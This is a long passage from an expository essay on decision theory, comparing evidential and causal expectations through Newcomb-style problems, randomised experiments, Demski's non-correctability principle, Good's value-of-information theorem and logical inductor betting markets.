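Everyone should announce Up after heads. Suppose the coin lands tails. If the Demon predicted Up for tails as well, he guesses at random, so announcing Up pays 34 on average and announcing Down pays 22. If he predicted Down for tails, announcing Up makes him guess heads and pays 40, while announcing Down makes him guess tails and pays 44. A Chooser who follows the evidential rule compares the two cases in which the prediction is right, 34 for Up and 44 for Down, and announces Down. An evidential Chooser therefore receives 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

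Causalists disagree about choices like this, in which each act is best if the Demon has predicted it. Under J. Dmitri Gallow's version of the theory, the Chooser compares each act's total across both predictions, which is 34 + 40 = 74 for Up and 22 + 44 = 66 for Down. The Chooser therefore always announces Up, which leaves the Demon guessing at random, and receives an average of (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

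Weatherson concludes only that evidentialists cannot argue for their theory by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer, not that Gallow is right. If the prize of 400 were instead anything between 0 and 60, the evidential Chooser would do better on average, even though nothing would have changed in the choice after tails, the only one on which the theories differ.

This works against the argument from average wealth, but it does not affect the sure-loss arguments. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that every theory does worse than some other in some problem, so they looked for a case in which an agent gives money away when it could have kept it. Weatherson's evidential Chooser never does this. The game also falls outside the class in which Demski claims the evidential rule is consistent, because the Demon responds to what Chooser would have announced if the coin had landed the other way.

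A 2019 example by Ian Wells is closer to the offer on Monday. An evidential agent pays in the first round to restrict its own choice in the second, and predictably does worse than a causal agent. Ahmed objected that the comparison is unfair because the two agents have different evidence about what they will later do. Weatherson replies that one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem also have different evidence, so Ahmed's objection would rule out the evidentialists' favourite comparison too.

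Bookmakers can also beat evidential agents, at least when memory loss is involved. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss, and erase her memory of any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of one half or one third when she wakes. Rachael Briggs constructed a Dutch book in 2010 against evidential agents who answer one third, and Conitzer published another against evidential agents in 2015. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) adds one against causal agents who answer one third. Christopher Hitchcock had already found one against causal agents who answer one half, so a causal agent can lose with either answer. According to the paper, this happens because a causal agent's choice depends partly on the values of outcomes it knows to be impossible. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor,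 those outcomes are the $0 and the $11.

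## Why would experiment bring the two together?

A bet on one's own action can expose a gap between the two expectations, and ordinary experience may do so too. An agent that repeatedly faces similar choices sees the results of its actions, and these should eventually reveal a wrong expectation. But by the gap formula, these results measure an action's evidential expectation. They also measure its counterfactual expectation only if something breaks the link between choosing the action and the circumstances in which it goes well or badly.

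### Letting a coin decide

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild form of a disease and half have a severe form. Their chances of recovery are as follows.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild form | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Severe form | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The drug raises the recovery rate for both mild and severe cases, but the doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and only 20% of the mild ones, so most of the treated patients were severely ill. The treated patients' recovery rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, while the untreated patients' rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. These evidential expectations make the drug look harmful. The counterfactual expectations show that it works, since 70% of patients would recover if the doctors gave it to everyone and 55% would if they gave it to nobody.

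Let s be the form of the disease and y recovery. The two calculations use the same chances of recovery and differ only in how they weight them:

P(y | a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(y | a, s)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(s) × P(y | a, s)

If a coin decides who gets the drug, half of the treated patients have the severe form, the same proportion as among all patients. P(s | a) then equals P(s), the two lines are the same, and the recovery rates in the records are 0.70 with the drug and 0.55 without it. The experimenters don't need to know that the disease has two forms, because a coin also balances causes that nobody has thought of.

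This works only if the coin is independent of the patients' health and actually determines who gets the drug. If doctors overrule it whenever a patient looks very ill, the severity of the disease again influences the treatment. The toss must also have no effect on the outcome except through the action. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, imagines a demon who boils the agent in oil if the agent is caught randomising. An experiment under this demon would measure the harm caused by tossing coins instead of the value of the actions.

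Demski's implementability assumption, that nothing causes the action directly except the agent's mixed strategy, is a requirement of the same kind. Demski found it the hardest of his four assumptions to accept, and he defended it by what an agent could learn. If an outside factor influences the action, an agent that experiments will find that the factor changes whenever the action does, and will mistake the factor for an effect of the action. This explains why a learner would come to believe the assumption, but not why the assumption would be true.

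An agent can also learn when randomising is worthwhile. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who foresees the agent's decision but not the result of a random device. An agent that decides on rock always loses. An agent that decides to play each move with probability one third breaks even, because the opponent foresees only the mixture. Demski thinks the agent could learn this by treating each mixture as a separate option and recording how well each one does. His proof sketch uses a trader that bets that no mixture will beat the equal one in the long run. If the trader loses money, the opponent is playing badly and the agent is doing better than the equal mixture. If the trader makes money, the agent learns to play the equal mixture. A full proof would also have to rule out an opponent who loses on purpose for a while to mislead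 the agent.

Forced exploration would supply this kind of randomness in every decision, but Demski wants agents to experiment only when they expect to gain from it. The agent chooses such an experiment for reasons, so unlike a coin toss, the choice may be correlated with the circumstances.

### Expectations that results keep correcting

If you suppose that 2 + 2 = 4, ordinary mathematics should be unchanged, because you have supposed something true. The consistency condition applies the same idea to actions. An agent that fully understands its situation should satisfy the condition, but a learner lacks that understanding, so some of its expectations will be wrong. Requiring only that the learner do well on average over the situations it considers possible guarantees nothing about the situation it is actually in.

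Demski proposes a requirement between these two: "you should not be able to systematically correct your counterfactuals." He models it on the standard for logical inductors. Under this principle, an agent may make any number of mistakes, but no simple rule should be able to keep improving its forecasts forever.

Suppose an agent keeps taking action a in similar circumstances. Its payoffs average edt(a), but its counterfactual expectation, cdt(a), stays 3 higher. Anyone could improve its forecasts for a by subtracting 3. The principle rules out an error this easy to correct, so cdt(a) must move towards edt(a). The principle doesn't constrain the forecast for an action the agent has stopped taking, because there are no further results to compare with it.

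Demski illustrates the principle with an unfair game of matching pennies. The agent chooses heads or tails, and the other player sees the choice before making his own. The agent gets 0 for the side it chooses and would have got 1 for the other. It learns that the winning side depends on its choice, so it tends to choose whichever side it least expects itself to choose. Its choices come to look random, and its counterfactual expectation for each side settles at 1/2, even though it gets 0 every time.

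Demski adds the option of not playing, which pays 1/4 for certain. An evidential agent expects 0 from either side, so it takes the 1/4. The counterfactual agent expects 1/2 from playing, so it keeps playing, and over a hundred rounds it passes up 25 and wins nothing. (Demski's post says "EDT agent" at this point, but the argument requires the CDT agent.)

In Demski's story, the other player sees the agent's choice and then responds to it, so his move is an effect of the agent's move. Pearl's procedure would therefore recompute his move, and both counterfactual expectations would be 0, so the story is not a problem for physical causal decision theory. The figure of 1/2 appears because Demski's formal setting allows any counterfactual beliefs. The story would be a problem for a physical causalist only if the other player foresaw the choice instead of seeing it, which would turn the game into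 Death in Damascus.

The physical causalist can then defend the figure of 1/2. If the agent chooses heads in half the rounds, heads pays 0 in those rounds and would have paid 1 in the others, for an average of 1/2. The forecast is right across all the rounds, and it looks wrong only because nobody collects what heads would have paid when the agent chose tails. Demski's principle counts only the rounds in which the agent took the action, so it favours the evidential expectation from the start, and the causalist may ask why only those rounds should matter. The most persuasive answer is the practical one that the agent is choosing between playing and a sure 1/4, and could never have received the uncollected payoffs by playing.

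Demski's colleague Sam Eisenstat thinks the problem lies in the game, which he calls an unfair environment because no choice of heads or tails could do well in it. His theorem about when an agent has no reason to envy another agent's sequence of actions assumes that situations like this don't arise. The agent must expect the same from the specific action it selects as from making a selection at all. The matching-pennies agent doesn't meet this condition, because it expects 1/2 from the side it selects but knows that playing brings 0.

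Eisenstat's assumption holds if the counterfactual and evidential expectations are equal for every action the agent might take. It also holds if the agent can predict its own choice, but nobody can build that ability into every agent, because someone could offer a prize that shrinks as the agent becomes more confident about what it will do. Demski concludes that equality is sufficient for results of this kind, but admits that he has no argument that it is necessary.

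### Why a patient agent might keep testing

The non-correctability principle applies only to actions that the agent keeps taking. If *a* has a low counterfactual expectation and a high evidential one, an agent that chooses by the counterfactual expectation will avoid *a* and never get the experience that could correct that expectation. Demski suggests that the gap between the two expectations gives the agent a reason to try *a*. His reasoning is roughly as follows.

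1. An agent faces a long series of similar decisions. It cares about the distant future and is sure that no single action can do permanent damage.
2. For some action a, cdt(a) and edt(a) remain far apart.
3. The agent's own conditional beliefs then suggest a rival hypothesis, that a would really bring edt(a). The agent has not refuted this hypothesis, so it should give it some positive probability.
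4. If the rival hypothesis is true, the agent could use that knowledge in every later decision. Finding out is therefore worth a lot.
5. The agent can find out only by doing a. The value of information raises the overall value of a, and the agent does not let a become too rare.
6. Each time it does a, it gets a result that can correct its expectations. It has a reason to continue until the gap has closed.

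This is an unproved conjecture. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* lists what a proof would probably have to assume. There must be no traps, or the agent must at least be confident that there are none. The agent must get enough feedback to tell how well it is doing, such as a reward after every action, and it must give enough weight to the future. Demski hopes for a stronger result, that only a belief in traps can stop an agent from exploring enough, but he leaves all of this open.

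He also expects that a convergence theorem for an agent with few restrictions on its counterfactual beliefs would have to assume that the environment contains no Newcomb-like problems, which he defines as problems where the two expectations differ. Such a theorem would show that an agent can learn by experiment that the expectations agree when they really do, but not that every lasting difference between them is a mistake. Demski wants to restrict the counterfactual beliefs themselves in order to get this stronger conclusion.

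### How much patience it takes

Suppose action b always yields a reward of 1. The few times the agent has done action a, it received 10, so edt(a) is 10. But the agent suspects that some hidden influence both prompted those choices and produced the rewards. It has a credence of only p that action a would yield 10 on an ordinary occasion, and otherwise it expects 0, so cdt(a) is 10p. Suppose also that one deliberate trial of action a would show whether it would yield 10 or 0 on an ordinary occasion.

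The agent discounts the future by a factor g, so that a payoff in the next round counts g times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff in the round after that counts g² times as much, and so on. A trial means giving up 1 now for an expected 10p, which costs 1 − 10p. With probability p, the agent discovers that it can earn 10 instead of 1 in every later round. This is worth 9g + 9g² + 9g³ + ..., or 9g/(1 − g). So testing pays if

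9pg/(1 − g) > 1 − 10p

If p is 0.01, cdt(a) is 0.1 and trying a has an expected immediate loss of 0.9. The expected later benefit is 0.09g/(1 − g), which exceeds 0.9 if g is above 10/11, or about 0.91. An agent with a g of 0.9 never tries a, so its gap of almost 10 remains. An agent with a g of 0.95 expects a later benefit of 1.71 and tries a. If a yields 10, cdt(a) rises to 10. If it yields 0, the agent learns that its records were misleading, and its evidential expectation for a deliberate choice of a falls to 0. The gap closes in both cases, but only the first outcome confirms the original evidential expectation.

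For any positive p below one tenth, testing is worthwhile once g exceeds (1 − 10p)/(1 − p), which is less than 1. (If p is above one tenth, a already looks better than b.) With a credence of one in ten thousand, g must be above about 0.9991. So in this example, Demski's reasoning works for every agent that is patient enough and has not ruled out the rival hypothesis.

Suppose there is also a small chance q that trying a leads to a loss of 100 in that round and every later round. For a patient agent, the trial then has an expected gain of 9p per round and an expected loss of 101q per round. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.0005, testing is still worthwhile, but only if g is above about 0.96. If q is 0.001, the expected loss of 0.101 per round exceeds the expected gain of 0.09, so testing isn't worthwhile at any level of patience. A more patient agent has even more reason not to test, because it gives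 more weight to losses in later rounds.

Demski accepts that the two expectations may never converge in an agent that is short-sighted or afraid of traps. He adds that the agent's evidential expectation for the untested action is also poorly informed, so the agent has little reason to move its counterfactual expectation towards the evidential one. This reply is sensible, but the gap then indicates ignorance about a rather than irrationality.

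### Gaps that are not worth closing

Information is valuable only if it might change a decision. Suppose again that b yields a reward of 1, and that a has a counterfactual expectation of 0.5 and an evidential expectation of 0. Trying a could at most confirm that it is even worse than the agent thought. The agent will choose b whatever the trial shows, so trying a gives up reward for information it can't use. Even a perfectly patient agent with no fear of traps may therefore never close the gap between the two expectations.

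Step 4 of Demski's argument therefore also requires that a would be worth choosing if its evidential value were correct. Many of the gaps between an agent's two expectations won't meet this condition, because most actions available at a given moment are bad choices according to both.

Experience may also correct an agent's choice before it fully corrects the agent's expectation. In unfair matching pennies, suppose the agent starts with an expectation of 1/2 and lowers it a little after each payoff of 0. When the expectation drops below 1/4, the agent stops playing and takes the sure 1/4, so it sees no more zeros. Its counterfactual expectation of playing stays just under 1/4, while its evidential expectation is 0. This gap does the agent no harm, so it has no reason to give up any payoff to close it.

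Demski's principle covers only actions that the agent keeps taking, so these cases don't conflict with it. But they do mean that experiment alone supports a weaker claim than equality for every action, namely that a patient agent has a reason to remove the gaps that may be leading it to worse outcomes.

### Optimal learners that stop too soon

In the worked example, a single trial is enough to show which action is better. Payoffs usually vary more than that, and when they do, even a perfectly rational learner may never find out which action is better.

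In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. The seller chooses among a finite number of prices, learns from each day's sales, and follows the policy with the highest expected total discounted profit. Rothschild showed that this seller may never discover the best price. The seller may reasonably settle on an inferior price and stop experimenting, and then learns nothing more about the better one.

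For example, an agent can choose action a or action b. Action b gives a reward of 1. Action a either gives 10 a fifth of the time, for an average of 2, or never gives anything, and the agent thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. A single reward of 10 from a would prove that a is the better action. Each reward of 0 from a makes it less likely that a is better, but does not rule it out.

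When the agent is indifferent between one more trial and giving up, the immediate cost of the trial equals its expected later benefit. Let π be the probability that a is the good kind. The trial brings 2π now instead of 1. With probability 0.2π it also reveals that a is worth 1 more than b in every later round. The agent should therefore give up when

2π + 0.2π × g/(1 − g) < 1

If g is 0.9, this happens when π falls below about 0.26. π is about 0.29 after four failures in a row and about 0.25 after five, so the agent gives up on a permanently after the fifth. If a really is the better action, the chance of five failures at the start is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In those cases the agent has made no mistake, but it ends up earning 1 per round when it could have averaged 2.

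Greater patience reduces the risk without removing it. If g is 0.99, the agent gives up only after fourteen failures, and the chance of fourteen failures from a good action is about 4%. For any fixed g below 1, a long enough run of bad luck will make the agent stop.

This example has no gap between the two expectations, because the agent's choice of a is no evidence about which kind of action a is. After five failures both expectations are about 0.49, and both are wrong if a is the good kind. Rothschild's result is a problem for step 6 of Demski's argument, which moves from a reason to test to a reason to keep testing until the question is settled. Another test becomes less valuable as the failures mount, and it may stop being worth running while the agent still has doubts. An agent that started with a gap can therefore stop while part of the gap remains. A theorem of the kind Demski wants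 could establish convergence with high probability for a patient agent, or in the limit as g approaches 1, but it couldn't guarantee convergence for a fixed amount of patience when the payoffs are noisy.

Forced exploration would solve this particular problem. An agent that tries a in at least 1% of rounds will eventually see a payoff of 10 if there is one to see. The drawback is that the agent must keep trying a in at least 1% of rounds even if a never yields that payoff.

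### When free information is unwelcome

Demski's argument assumes that a rational agent values useful information. The usual support for this is a theorem, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, that an agent should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Skyrms found that Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in the 1920s.

The proof compares an agent that chooses now with one that sees the experiment's result first. The first agent must pick one action for all possible results, so it gets the highest total that any single action can provide. The second can pick the best action for each result, and the total of these maxima can't be lower. In the worked example with p = 0.01, an agent that chooses now takes b and gets 1. If it could learn a's payoff for free before choosing, it would expect 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09. The difference of 0.09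 is the 9p from the formula for testing.

Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. The experiment must not interfere with what it measures. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello breaks this condition when he proves that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also expect to learn sensibly from the result and then choose the best action. Someone who expects a mindworm to make them believe the opposite of whatever they observe, for example, has good reason not to run the experiment.

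The theorem can fail under the evidential rule even when the agent expects to learn and choose perfectly well. Skyrms considers a Newcomb agent who may look inside the large box before choosing, where the predictor is as reliable about people who receive this offer as about anyone else. With the small prizes and a perfect predictor, an evidential agent knows that it would take both boxes after seeing inside the large one. It therefore treats looking as a sign that the box is empty and assigns it a value of 1. It assigns a value of 10 to taking only the large box without looking, so it refuses the free information. The causal agent is indifferent to looking, because it will take both boxes whatever it sees.

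*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's general conclusion clearly false. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow suggest instead that one should aim to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only if it is a way of doing this. Looking into Newcomb's box is not, since the agent takes both boxes whatever she sees. Trying a in the worked example is, because the agent will continue with a if it pays and return to b if it doesn't.

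Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory if the information is free and only informs the agent about the state of the world. But a causal agent may also refuse free evidence if looking is itself a sign of something. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) discusses an example from Patrick Maher (1990). A psychologist called Finkelstein has put a coin in each of two closed boxes, one black and one white. The agent may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up, and the bet is worth 1 if it is and −2 if it isn't. Before deciding, the agent may look in the white box for free. Finkelstein has tried to predict whether the agent will look, and he left the black box's coin heads up if he thought the agent would. The probability of heads in the black box is 0.5 at first and 0.6 given that the agent looks.

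The agent's decision depends on how informative the white box is. Suppose that the white coin shows heads with probability 7/12 if the black coin is heads up, and with probability 3/8 if it is not. An agent that has looked starts with a probability of 0.6 that the black coin is heads up, and if it sees heads on the white coin, it raises that probability to 0.7. It then bets, because the bet's expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. If it sees tails, it doesn't bet.

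Before it has decided whether to look, the causal agent evaluates this plan with a probability of 0.5 for the black coin, since looking can't turn the coin over. Its counterfactual expectation of looking is

0.5 × 7/12 × 1 − 0.5 × 3/8 × 2 = −0.08

If the causal agent doesn't look, it won't bet, and it gets 0. It declines to look because, by its present probabilities, looking would make it too optimistic and lead it into a bad bet. The evidential expectation of looking uses the probability of 0.6 and comes to 0.05, so the evidential agent looks. This case fits Gallow's general description of the two rules in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, which is that the causal agent tries to improve the world and the evidential agent tries to give itself good news about it.

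This matters for Demski's argument because an action with a gap is always a test of this kind. According to the gap formula, cdt(a) and edt(a) can differ only if doing a carries information about how well a would go. When the test consists of doing a, the agent therefore gives itself evidence about the answer just by deciding to test. Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that a causal agent will want such a test, even when it would lose nothing by testing. The agent in the worked example did want it, because its credence of 0.01 in the rival hypothesis was enough when the possible gain was added up over many later rounds. But the agent decides whether to test by using its counterfactual expectation of the test, which is the kind of expectation the test was supposed to correct.

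Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proposes to repair causal decision theory with the ratifiability requirement. He proves that looking is always ratifiable. Once the agent supposes that it will look, it uses the probability of 0.6 throughout, and looking can't be worse than not looking. In the example, looking is worth 0.05 and not looking is worth 0. But not looking is also ratifiable in this example. The probability of heads given that the agent doesn't look is 0.4, and with that probability looking is worth about −0.22. The requirement therefore allows the agent either to make the test or to skip it, whereas Demski needs an agent that will make it.

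Dziurosz-Serafinowicz also gives a version with different numbers, in which not looking is forbidden. That version assumes that looking is evidence about the coin but not looking isn't. An agent that considers both acts possible can't consistently believe this, because if heads is more likely than average given one act, it must be less likely than average given the other. His proof about looking doesn't depend on this assumption.

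An agent that always waits for more information can end up worse off, even if the information is free at every step. Skyrms describes an agent that must choose one of three shells, where a very good predictor has already placed money according to which shell he expects the agent to choose. If he expects shell 1, he puts 10 cents there. If he expects shell 2, he puts $10 there and $100 under shell 3. If he expects shell 3, he puts $20 there and $200 under shell 2. An agent that starts out hesitating between shells 2 and 3 finds that each looks worse as soon as it leans towards it. If it keeps taking this into account, it never decides and gets nothing, so it would have done better to choose at once. Each further round of thought may look worthwhile on its own, but an agent that always takes another round never acts. An agent that always makes one more experiment is in a similar position.

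### Rival hypotheses with the same results

When payoffs are noisy, the agent can make progress by repeating the trial. But no number of trials will help if the agent never finds out how well an action turned out, or finds out only after making all the decisions that the knowledge could have improved. This is why Demski includes good feedback among his assumptions.

A more basic difficulty arises if two hypotheses predict the same payoff whenever the agent does a, and differ only on what a would have yielded when the agent did something else. Hypotheses about Newcomb's problem are the standard example. Trials of a provide no evidence about E(C | not a), so they leave the relative probabilities of the two hypotheses unchanged. Demski accepts that experiment alone can't decide between such hypotheses. An agent with unrestricted counterfactual beliefs can then choose between them only by how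 plausible it found them at the start.

Such an agent also has no reason to experiment. It knows in advance that the trial will not change its mind about which hypothesis is right, so the value of information is zero. This is true however patient the agent is, because the information has no value in any later round either.

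## Can repeated play of Newcomb's problem settle the disagreement?

An agent that plays the $1 and $10 version of Newcomb's problem a thousand times against a perfect predictor will find that taking one box always pays $10 and taking both always pays $1. It seems the agent should learn something from this pattern about what its choices cause. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* works through this case for a logical inductor, whose beliefs come from a market in which successful traders gain influence.

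Each round of repeated play must still be Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking one box then causes the large box to be full in the next round, so the agent gives up $1 now for $10 later. Even physical causal decision theory would recommend taking one box, unless the agent hardly cared about the next round. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, excludes such motives by counting only the money from a single episode, which he thinks probably means that nobody may play twice. He notes that the philosopher J. L. Mackie considered repeated play in 1977 and thought it contrary to the spirit of the problem. Demski's version avoids the difficulty by comparing only what each choice would pay in the current round.

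### Two hypotheses that fit every record

Before choosing, the agent assigns probability p to taking one box in this round. Demski compares two hypotheses about what each choice would pay.

| | Physical hypothesis | Logical hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing would pay | 10p | 10 |
| Two-boxing would pay | 1 + 10p | 1 |

The physical hypothesis gives the expectations of physical causal decision theory, where p is the probability that the large box is full. The logical hypothesis gives those of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory.

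Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it will take both boxes. Two-boxing is then worth $1.10 on the physical hypothesis and $1 on the logical one. The agent takes both boxes and receives $1, which is close to both forecasts. One-boxing is worth $0.10 on the physical hypothesis and $10 on the logical one, but the agent doesn't one-box. An agent that mostly believes the physical hypothesis will usually be this predictable, because two-boxing looks better by $1 whatever p is.

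The agent becomes hard to predict only when the two actions look about equally good. Let w be its credence in the logical hypothesis. Weighting the two columns of the table by 1 − w and w gives

one-boxing: 10w + (1 − w) × 10p

two-boxing: w + (1 − w) × (1 + 10p)

The first line exceeds the second by 10w − 1, so the agent is undecided when w is 0.1. If p is 0.5, the two actions are worth 5 and 6 under the physical hypothesis, and 10 and 1 under the logical hypothesis. Whichever action the agent takes, the payoff equals the action's value under the logical hypothesis and differs by 5 from its value under the physical one. It seems that a few rounds like this should discredit the physical hypothesis.

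But once the agent has taken one box, it is certain that it did so, and therefore that the predictor foresaw it. With p equal to 1, one-boxing is worth $10 and two-boxing $11 under the physical hypothesis, so an agent who believes that hypothesis should expect to find $10 after taking one box. The consistency condition requires the agent to accept that one-boxing would have paid $10, since it did, but allows it to believe that two-boxing would have paid $11. No later round can refute this belief, because each round has its own prediction and its own boxes.

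The records don't include the gap formula's term E(C | not a), which is the average an action would have paid in the rounds where the agent did something else. For one-boxing, this average is 0 on the physical hypothesis and 10 on the logical one. For two-boxing, it is 11 on the physical hypothesis and 1 on the logical one.

Since the hypotheses differ only in these unobserved numbers, an agent that updates by conditionalising keeps the same w forever. Suppose one agent starts with a w of 0.05 and another with 0.2. The first takes both boxes every time and has $1,000 after a thousand rounds, while the second takes one box every time and has $10,000. No payoff surprises either agent. Even studying the second agent's accounts would not change the first agent's mind, since it already believed that agents who take one box find it full.

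### Open bets and refunded bets

In a logical inductor's market, traders that forecast well gain money, which gives them more influence over prices. Whether the agent comes to believe the logical hypothesis therefore depends on how the market settles bets, because that determines whether traders that back the hypothesis can profit.

A contract on a counterfactual pays whatever a given action would pay in this round. If the agent takes one box, the one-boxing contract settles at 10. The two-boxing contract never settles, because no later event reveals what two-boxing would have paid. Its price therefore depends on what traders believe it is worth.

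Suppose traders who back the physical hypothesis dominate the market and p is 0.5. The one-boxing contract then costs 5 and the two-boxing contract costs 6. A trader who backs the logical hypothesis thinks they are worth 10 and 1, so it buys the first and sells the second. If the agent takes one box, the trader gains 5 on the first contract but loses 5 on the second, whose price rises from 6 to 11. Demski writes that money bet on a payoff of 1 from two-boxing "is probably lost for good."

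By contrast, the market cancels a conditional bet and returns the stake if the agent doesn't take the action. The table shows the same trader's gains and losses at the same prices under both rules.

| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Open contract on one-boxing, bought at 5 | +5 | −5 |
| Open contract on two-boxing, sold at 6 | −5 | +5 |
| **Total with open contracts** | **0** | **0** |
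| Refunded bet on one-boxing, bought at 5 | +5 | 0 |
| Refunded bet on two-boxing, sold at 6 | 0 | +5 |
| **Total with refunded bets** | **+5** | **+5** |

Demski asks whether traders who back the logical hypothesis must steadily lose money on open contracts or can break even. Those who stake equal amounts on the two contracts break even at market prices, because under the physical hypothesis two-boxing is always worth exactly 1 more than one-boxing. A trader who bets on only one of the contracts wins or loses depending on what the agent does, and gains nothing on average. Either way, these traders gain no influence, so the agent keeps believing the physical hypothesis and earns $1 a round.

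With refunded bets, the trader gains 5 whatever the agent does. Anyone who keeps offering prices of 5 and 6 will eventually run out of money, so the prices will move to 10 and 1. An agent that chooses by these prices takes one box and earns $10 a round.

The prices move to the evidential expectations because those are the fair prices of the refunded bets. Let c be the fair price of a refunded bet on the payoff of one-boxing. With probability 0.5 the agent takes one box and the bet pays 10, and with probability 0.5 the market refunds c. So c = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c, which rearranges to the ratio formula for edt(one-box), c = (0.5 × 10) / 0.5 = 10.

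A causalist can therefore deny that the refunded market shows the logical hypothesis is right. A careful believer in the physical hypothesis would never have offered a refunded bet on one-boxing at 5, because she agrees that the agent will receive $10 given that it takes one box. She meant 5 as an estimate of what one-boxing would pay, whether or not the agent does it. The traders who ran out of money had priced a conditional bet at a counterfactual expectation, a mistake the physical hypothesis does not require. This reply seems right as far as the evidence goes. Choosing refunded bets means choosing to be guided by the evidential expectation, and the payoffs don't force an agent to do so. Demski has to defend that choice on other grounds, such as the betting argument or the principle that an agent's forecasts should not be systematically correctable.

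The agent also learns nothing from refunded bets about an action it never takes, because the market cancels every bet on that action. Scott Garrabrant, who co-invented logical inductors, described the general difficulty in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) as the first obstacle, that untaken actions are not observable. A reader of the post pointed out that a trader with a false conditional forecast loses money only if the condition sometimes comes true, even if the market gives it some probability. In the repeated game, an agent that has settled on two boxes would need some reason to take one box occasionally before the prices of refunded bets could correct it.

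### Is the physical believer failing to learn?

Demski calls the behaviour of the market with open contracts pathological. An agent should be able to learn that a $10 note is worth more than a $5 note by trying both. In the repeated game the agent can also try both options, and one pays ten times as much, yet the agent never comes to prefer it. Demski blames the rule that lets an unobservable payoff of $11 outweigh the payoffs the agent has received.

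Eisenstat once thought that the agent's beliefs could be perfectly reasonable. Suppose the agent expects two-boxing to pay more in the current round, and so takes one box only as an experiment. It may then believe that the predictor fills the large box when the agent is going to take one box to learn something, but would leave it empty if the agent took one box for the money.

An agent that experiments in one round out of a hundred would receive $10 in that round and $1 in each of the others, an average of $1.09. If it began taking one box in every round to get the $10, it would receive nothing. Its records fit this belief perfectly, but they would look the same if the predictor filled the box for anyone who took one box, whatever their reason. The agent can't find out which is true by experiment, because taking one box to find out is another experiment, and the predictor rewards it.

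Demski accepts that an agent in this position cannot learn. He denies that this justifies a general rule that keeps the physical hypothesis dominant forever, because the same rule prevents learning in the ordinary repeated game. But he asks whether a rule that favours the logical hypothesis would do badly against a predictor that rewards only experiments.

An agent that trusted its records would do badly at first. It would see the $10 from its experiments, start taking one box for the money, and receive nothing. But if it kept separate records for choices made as experiments and choices made for the money, these failures would give it the evidence that Eisenstat's agent can never get. Each such round would cost it the $1 it could have had by taking both boxes. An agent that wrongly suspects an ordinary predictor of rewarding only experiments gives up $9 in every round and never finds out.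 This difference in costs favours trusting the records, although it does not show that the suspicion is false. Demski himself suggests that an agent with unrestricted counterfactual beliefs may have an advantage in some situations where nobody can learn, because it might happen to start with the right belief. Eisenstat later accepted Demski's betting argument, and according to Demski the two now largely agree.

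### What causalists think the payoffs leave out

A causalist need not suspect the predictor of a trick. After taking one box, the agent can look in the small box it left behind and count $11 across the two. After taking both, it can see that the large box was empty. Everyone can therefore agree on what the boxes held in every round. The dispute is over whether, in the rounds where the agent took one box, the $11 would still have been there if it had taken both, and no one can settle that from a record of payoffs or contents.

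Causalists reply by appealing to how the boxes are filled. Neal describes a predictor that sorts people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and looks up how often people in each category have taken one box. The predictor fills the box before the participant starts to deliberate, so taking one box is only evidence that she belongs to a category whose members tend to take one box. Neal thinks that once people picture such a concrete mechanism, they will see that taking both boxes is right. In his view, a predictor with good data should produce the regular payoffs, and they don't count against two-boxing.

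Repeated play can support the causalist directly if the predictor foresees a person's tendencies but not her individual choices. Neal imagines that half of all participants take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor identifies each person's group without error, and predicts one box for the first group and both boxes for the second. It is right about 80% of the people who take one box and 80% of those who take both. With the small prizes, the average payoffs are as follows.

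| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First group (large box full) | $10 | $11 |
| Second group (large box empty) | $0 | $1 |
| Everyone together | $8 | $3 |

A survey of all participants makes one-boxing look better by $5. But a member of the first group who plays many times will sometimes take both boxes, and her own records will show that she gets $11 when she does. She has observed what two-boxing pays when the large box is full, and the logical hypothesis, on which two-boxing pays $1, is wrong about her individual choices. (If she concluded that she should always take both boxes, the predictor would move her to the second group and she would get $1.)

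The records in Demski's game are uninformative only because his predictor foresees every choice. Neal argues that such nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. If consciousness depends only on which processes a system carries out, a participant could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. The simulation's choice causes the large box to be full or empty, so Neal thinks causal decision theory recommends taking one box here. With the small prizes, a participant who cares only about what the real person receives should take one box if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that she is the simulation. Below that, the possible gain of $10 is too unlikely to make up for the $1 she would probably lose.

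### What a proof would need, and what later work has proved

Because the records fit both hypotheses equally well, a proof that the two expectations converge in this game would have to rely on the restriction Demski wants to place on counterfactual beliefs. It would have to show that an agent under this restriction, given good feedback, comes to value each action at its evidential expectation. Demski considers imposing the restriction either by adding axioms about counterfactuals or by replacing open contracts with something like refunded bets. Either way, he wants the two expectations to approach each other over time without being equal at every moment, because he thinks an agent needs some freedom to let them differ when it reasons about actions it will not take. An earlier scheme described by Benson-Tilsen also trained a market to forecast the results of each possible action, but he expected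 it to suffer from misleading beliefs of this kind about what other actions would do.

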